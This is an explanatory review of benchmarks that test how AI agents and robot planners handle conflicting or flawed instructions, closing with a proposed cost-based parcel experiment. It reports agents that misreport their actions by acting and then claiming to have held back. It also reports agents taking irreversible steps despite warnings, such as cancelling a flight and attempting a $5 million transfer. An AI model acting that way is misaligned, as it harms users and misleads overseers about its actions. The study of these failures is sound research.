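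The hardest flaw for the 17 models was conflicting evidence, which can look a lot like a conflict between redundant fields. In one task, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. The file's data gives the year as 2024, but the registry of reports lists it as 2025. The models got an average of 28 per cent of pairs right on this type of flaw, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 40 per cent.

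An agent discovers this kind of conflict only by using its tools. In 74 per cent of failures on flaws that emerge during a task, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output, and the agent went ahead anyway.

Some agents objected only after acting. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, which left the user without a seat. Across all the flawed tasks, the outcomes were:

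| What the agent did | Share of runs (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Held back and said so | 59.9 |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7 |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8 |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6 |

The share in the last row is small, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 behaved this way in about one in ten of their flawed tasks that involved changing something. An agent can avoid the flight problem by comparing every part of the request before its first irreversible step. A developer could enforce that order with a checkpoint like the one Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built.

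The agents also didn't become more careful when more was at stake. They held back correctly on 58.5 per cent of flawed tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them. A developer who wants an agent to ask more often about a $400 parcel than a $20 one shouldn't assume it will do so unprompted.

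### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

A model that doesn't mention a conflict may have missed it, or may have noticed it and chosen which demand to follow. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *ConInstruct*. They took 100 writing tasks and added contradictory demands, such as that an email have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. In one experiment, they asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict. In another, they gave models the instructions to follow and observed how the models responded.

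Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 per cent at detecting conflicts, on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when it was simply given instructions containing one or two conflicts, it alerted the user in only 45 per cent of cases, asking for clarification in 36 per cent and choosing a side and saying so in 9 per cent. GPT-4o scored 84.9 per cent at detection but wrote the text without mentioning the conflict in 97.5 per cent of cases.

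Asking "Is there a conflict here?" prompts a model to look for one. Without that question, it may never have compared the two demands, so the gap, though real, doesn't show that the models knew about the conflict and didn't mention it.

These conflicts also concern the form of a text, where a silent choice does little harm. A user who gets five sentences instead of ten can see this at once and ask for another version, so a model may be behaving sensibly when it writes an email first and waits for complaints. But someone whose parcel has gone to the wrong country may not find out for a week, so we can't infer from the 45 per cent how often the model would mention a conflict about a delivery.

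When the models chose a side, they tended to follow the later demand. If agents treat tool calls the same way, swapping the order of the name and the coordinates on a form could change where a parcel goes, even though the order is no evidence of what the person meant. ConInstruct didn't test tool calls, but a developer can easily check for this by running the same requests in both orders.

He and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked about 96 of 100 instructions with a single conflict, up from 1, but it also raised false alarms on 40 of 100 instructions without a conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7 to 82, with 28 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 contains a real conflict, GPT-4o would ask about 400 needless questions for every useful one at these rates.

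### Silent repairs that turn out right

Tests rarely measure how often a model chooses correctly when it resolves a conflict without mentioning it. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer than most in *SCICONVBENCH*. They planted contradictions in 572 scientific problems, from fluid mechanics to differential equations. A contradiction might be a pipe whose stated radius isn't half its stated diameter. The model could ask questions, one at a time, of a simulated user who knew the intended problem, and then had to write a corrected version.

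In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of problems that the model got right after raising the contradictions with the user. The second is the percentage that it got right without doing so.

| Model | Fluid mechanics | Solid mechanics | Materials science | Differential equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 / 3 | 92 / 2 | 61 / 13 | 86 / 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 / 2 | 78 / 8 | 52 / 16 | 71 / 18 |
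| GPT-5.2 | 51 / 3 | 72 / 11 | 47 / 16 | 42 / 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 / 10 | 59 / 16 | 52 / 16 | 0 / 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 / 6 | 25 / 30 | 22 / 26 | 63 / 7 |

Most of the second figures can't be read as success rates for silent repair, because the table doesn't show how many silent repairs failed. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on differential equations, where it raised none of the contradictions, so all its repairs were silent. It reached the intended problem in 23 of the 73 problems, or 32 per cent. After asking, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86 per cent of the same problems right. Some of that large gap may come from differences between the models rather than from asking.

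The benchmark also reports a detection rate, the share of planted contradictions that a model explicitly pointed out before it finished. This ranged from zero to 59 per cent, depending on the model and the field. The rate deserves little weight, because the models that graded the conversations agreed with human graders on only about half of the 40 cases compared. It also misses cases where a model fixes a contradiction without pointing it out, for example by asking "What is the radius?"

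All these figures come from models that were told to check for contradictions. When the researchers removed that guidance, the share of problems Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved by asking fell by 18 points in fluid mechanics and 11 points in materials science.

Agents that chose without asking did much better in *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use websites with the help of first-person images. *EgoUseBench* reviewed the 78 successes in 112 runs with ambiguous requests and found that in 69 of them, the agent had picked the right item while at least two were still plausible. Even if all 34 failures were also guesses, at least two thirds of the guesses were right (69 out of 103). A sensible guess may have been easier to make for these ambiguous requests than for conflicting ones. But together with the differential equations, these results suggest that whether a silent choice succeeds depends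 heavily on how strongly the context points to one answer.

Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026), in *EA-Bench*, also found that many successes relied on guesses. They gave nine models office tasks with missing, superfluous or conflicting information. On the easier tasks, these flaws cut accuracy by between 5.3 and 24.5 percentage points, and 22.7 per cent of the successful results came from agents that hadn't obtained the information they needed. In failed attempts, all nine models also requested information fewer times, on average, than the task required. The figures combine all the types of flaw, so they don't show the effect of conflicts alone.

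A benchmark that scores only the result gives a lucky guess the same score as a skilled choice. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will keep choosing correctly needs to see what evidence the agent had, as well as where it sent the parcel.

### Robots that match half a description

A robot can make the same kind of mistake with an ordinary phrase such as "yellow lemon", which identifies an object by both its colour and the type of fruit. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control models in simulated scenes with one correct object and several distractors. The best model, π0.5, failed to reach the right object in 18 of 100 scenes that used familiar types of object. In 15 of those 18, it lifted something that shared an obvious feature with the target. For example, when told to fetch the yellow lemon, it went for a yellow bottle of lotion.

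Those scenes did contain a lemon, so the two clues didn't conflict. The researchers also named objects that weren't there, which is closer to a request that no target fits. The robot still reached for something in 99 of 100 scenes and lifted an object in 66. It did about the same when it received no instruction, so it wasn't using the language to decide whether to act. When the description fit a visible object, changing the words did change which object the robot went for, so it was using the language to choose a target.

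An agent booking a parcel delivery could fail in the same way if it matched "Cambridge" and ignored "Massachusetts". It would find a real place and complete a valid booking, and nothing in the booking tool's response would suggest a problem.

Models that plan a robot's actions from images also tend to proceed when an instruction is flawed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,069 flawed instructions, of which 837 contained a contradiction, such as asking for a block "without touching it". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39 per cent of all the instructions. The researchers found 180 failures in which GPT-5.4 had turned contradictory demands into an ordinary plan.

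Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it hold back less often. This seems to contradict the look-or-ask tests, where more effort made gpt-oss-120b far more likely to open a second record and stop, probably because the agent in those tests had more evidence to find. A robot planner with a single image has nothing else to look up, so it may use the extra reasoning to invent a workaround. For the Cambridge parcel, more reasoning probably helps if the agent can read a log, but may do harm if it has only the two values.

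A cautious prompt with examples raised the rate of holding back to 93.6 per cent for one planner and 88.6 per cent for another. Every instruction in the test was flawed, so the results don't show how many sound instructions the same prompt would block.

### How the tests score a silent choice

These benchmarks give good evidence about whether agents notice and report conflicts, but much less about which policy works best, because most of them count silent resolution as a failure whatever the result. An agent that silently chose the right account would still fail KC-Bench, and one that acted and disclosed its doubts would fail AgentAbstain. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), which tests agents on phone screens, counts any claim of success on a conflicting task as a critical failure.

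That scoring makes sense for those tasks. A shop shouldn't open an account for someone who gives the wrong name, and no phone agent can use a feature that doesn't exist. But a parcel with a bad lookup still has a correct destination, and an agent that reads the log and sends the parcel there has done what the person wanted. If a benchmark counts this as a failure by definition, its results can't show that asking would have been better.

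*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores results in a way that could compare the policies. It starts with a complete description of a website, which a simulated user then distorts. One type of user makes demands that can't all be met. If the agent identifies the contradiction, this user defends it briefly and then reveals the true requirement. The agent can ask, build, check its work or submit at any point. Its score depends on how much of the original description the finished site satisfies, so an agent that chooses without mentioning the contradiction gets credit for that choice only if it is right.

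The researchers report that leading models often built from flawed instructions without checking what the user meant, which they call "blind execution". This finding isn't specific to conflicts, because users who contradicted themselves were only one of four types. The others said too little, rambled or described everything in terms of feelings.

Another limit is that the studies tested older models. Two of them used GPT-4o, and the strongest models in AgentAbstain were Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the results above include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In the look-or-ask tests, newer models did much better when the conflict was visible, but not when a tool hid the second match. So the low scores probably understate what current agents can do when they see both values, but better models won't help much if an app passes on only one.

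None of these benchmarks gives an agent the same two values while varying where each came from. Two studies from October 2026 come close. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* puts one value in the agent's memory of the user and a conflicting one in a file of task instructions, such as two addresses for the same software deployment. The value in the agent's tool call shows which source it used. *Position, Role or Label?* offers models five options that set the same key to different values, and also infers their choice from their actions. Both designs can reveal a bias towards one source. To find out whether that bias helps, researchers would also need to know which value the person meant.

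### An experiment that would compare the policies

The Cambridge parcel suggests a suitable test. It would work like this:

1. Researchers collect 500 pairs of places that share a name. For each pair they write a request that names one place and gives the coordinates of the other.
2. Each request gets two possible histories. In one, the person typed the name and software looked up the coordinates. In the other, the person dropped a pin and software filled in the name. The person's own entry is right 97 per cent of the time, and the researchers know the true destination in every case.
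3. The agent sees a log of the history in half of the runs and only the two values in the other half.
4. A mistake costs either $20 or $400, and the agent knows which.
5. The agent can ask the sender, or act and disclose while there is time to undo the booking, or do neither.
6. The score is the total cost of mistakes, questions and delays. Mentioning the conflict earns nothing by itself.

This gives 24 combinations of conditions. Running each one 500 times would measure an error rate of 3 per cent to within about 1.5 percentage points, and would take 12,000 runs per model. The cost looks manageable, since Somasekharan and colleagues spent about $271 on outside models for their whole benchmark. More than half of that went on grading, which ordinary software could do here by checking the destination.

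The design includes a check for whether the requests contain clues to their history. If the agent can't see the log or ask, its error rates for the two histories should add up to about 100 per cent, whatever it does. A clearly lower total would mean that the requests did contain clues, perhaps because the coordinates of dropped pins had more decimal places than looked-up ones.

If the two histories are equally common, we can use simple arithmetic to predict how the policies will compare. For the table, we assume that a question costs $1 and always gets a correct answer, and that holding a parcel until the sender corrects it costs $15.

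| Policy | Average cost if a mistake costs $20 | Average cost if a mistake costs $400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the field the person entered, using the log | $0.60 | $12 |
| Always follow the name | $10 | $200 |
| Ask the sender | $1 | $1 |
| Hold the parcel | $15 | $15 |

When the agent has a log and a mistake would cost $20, silently following the person's own entry is the cheapest policy, though most current benchmarks would mark it as a failure. When a mistake would cost $400, asking is much cheaper. If nobody can answer, following the log is still slightly better than holding the parcel, but without a log the agent should hold it. The experiment would show whether real agents change their behaviour in these ways or treat every conflict alike.

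The researchers should also include requests whose fields agree or differ by only about 60 metres, to count false alarms. They should put the coordinates first in half of the runs, because ConInstruct found a tendency to follow whatever comes last. Some of the senders should be real people, who may not know the answer or may approve a suggestion out of habit.

A further version could put the wrong history in one log out of ten. When a mistake costs $20, following the log would then cost about $2.50 on average, up from $0.60, and asking would cost less even for cheap parcels.
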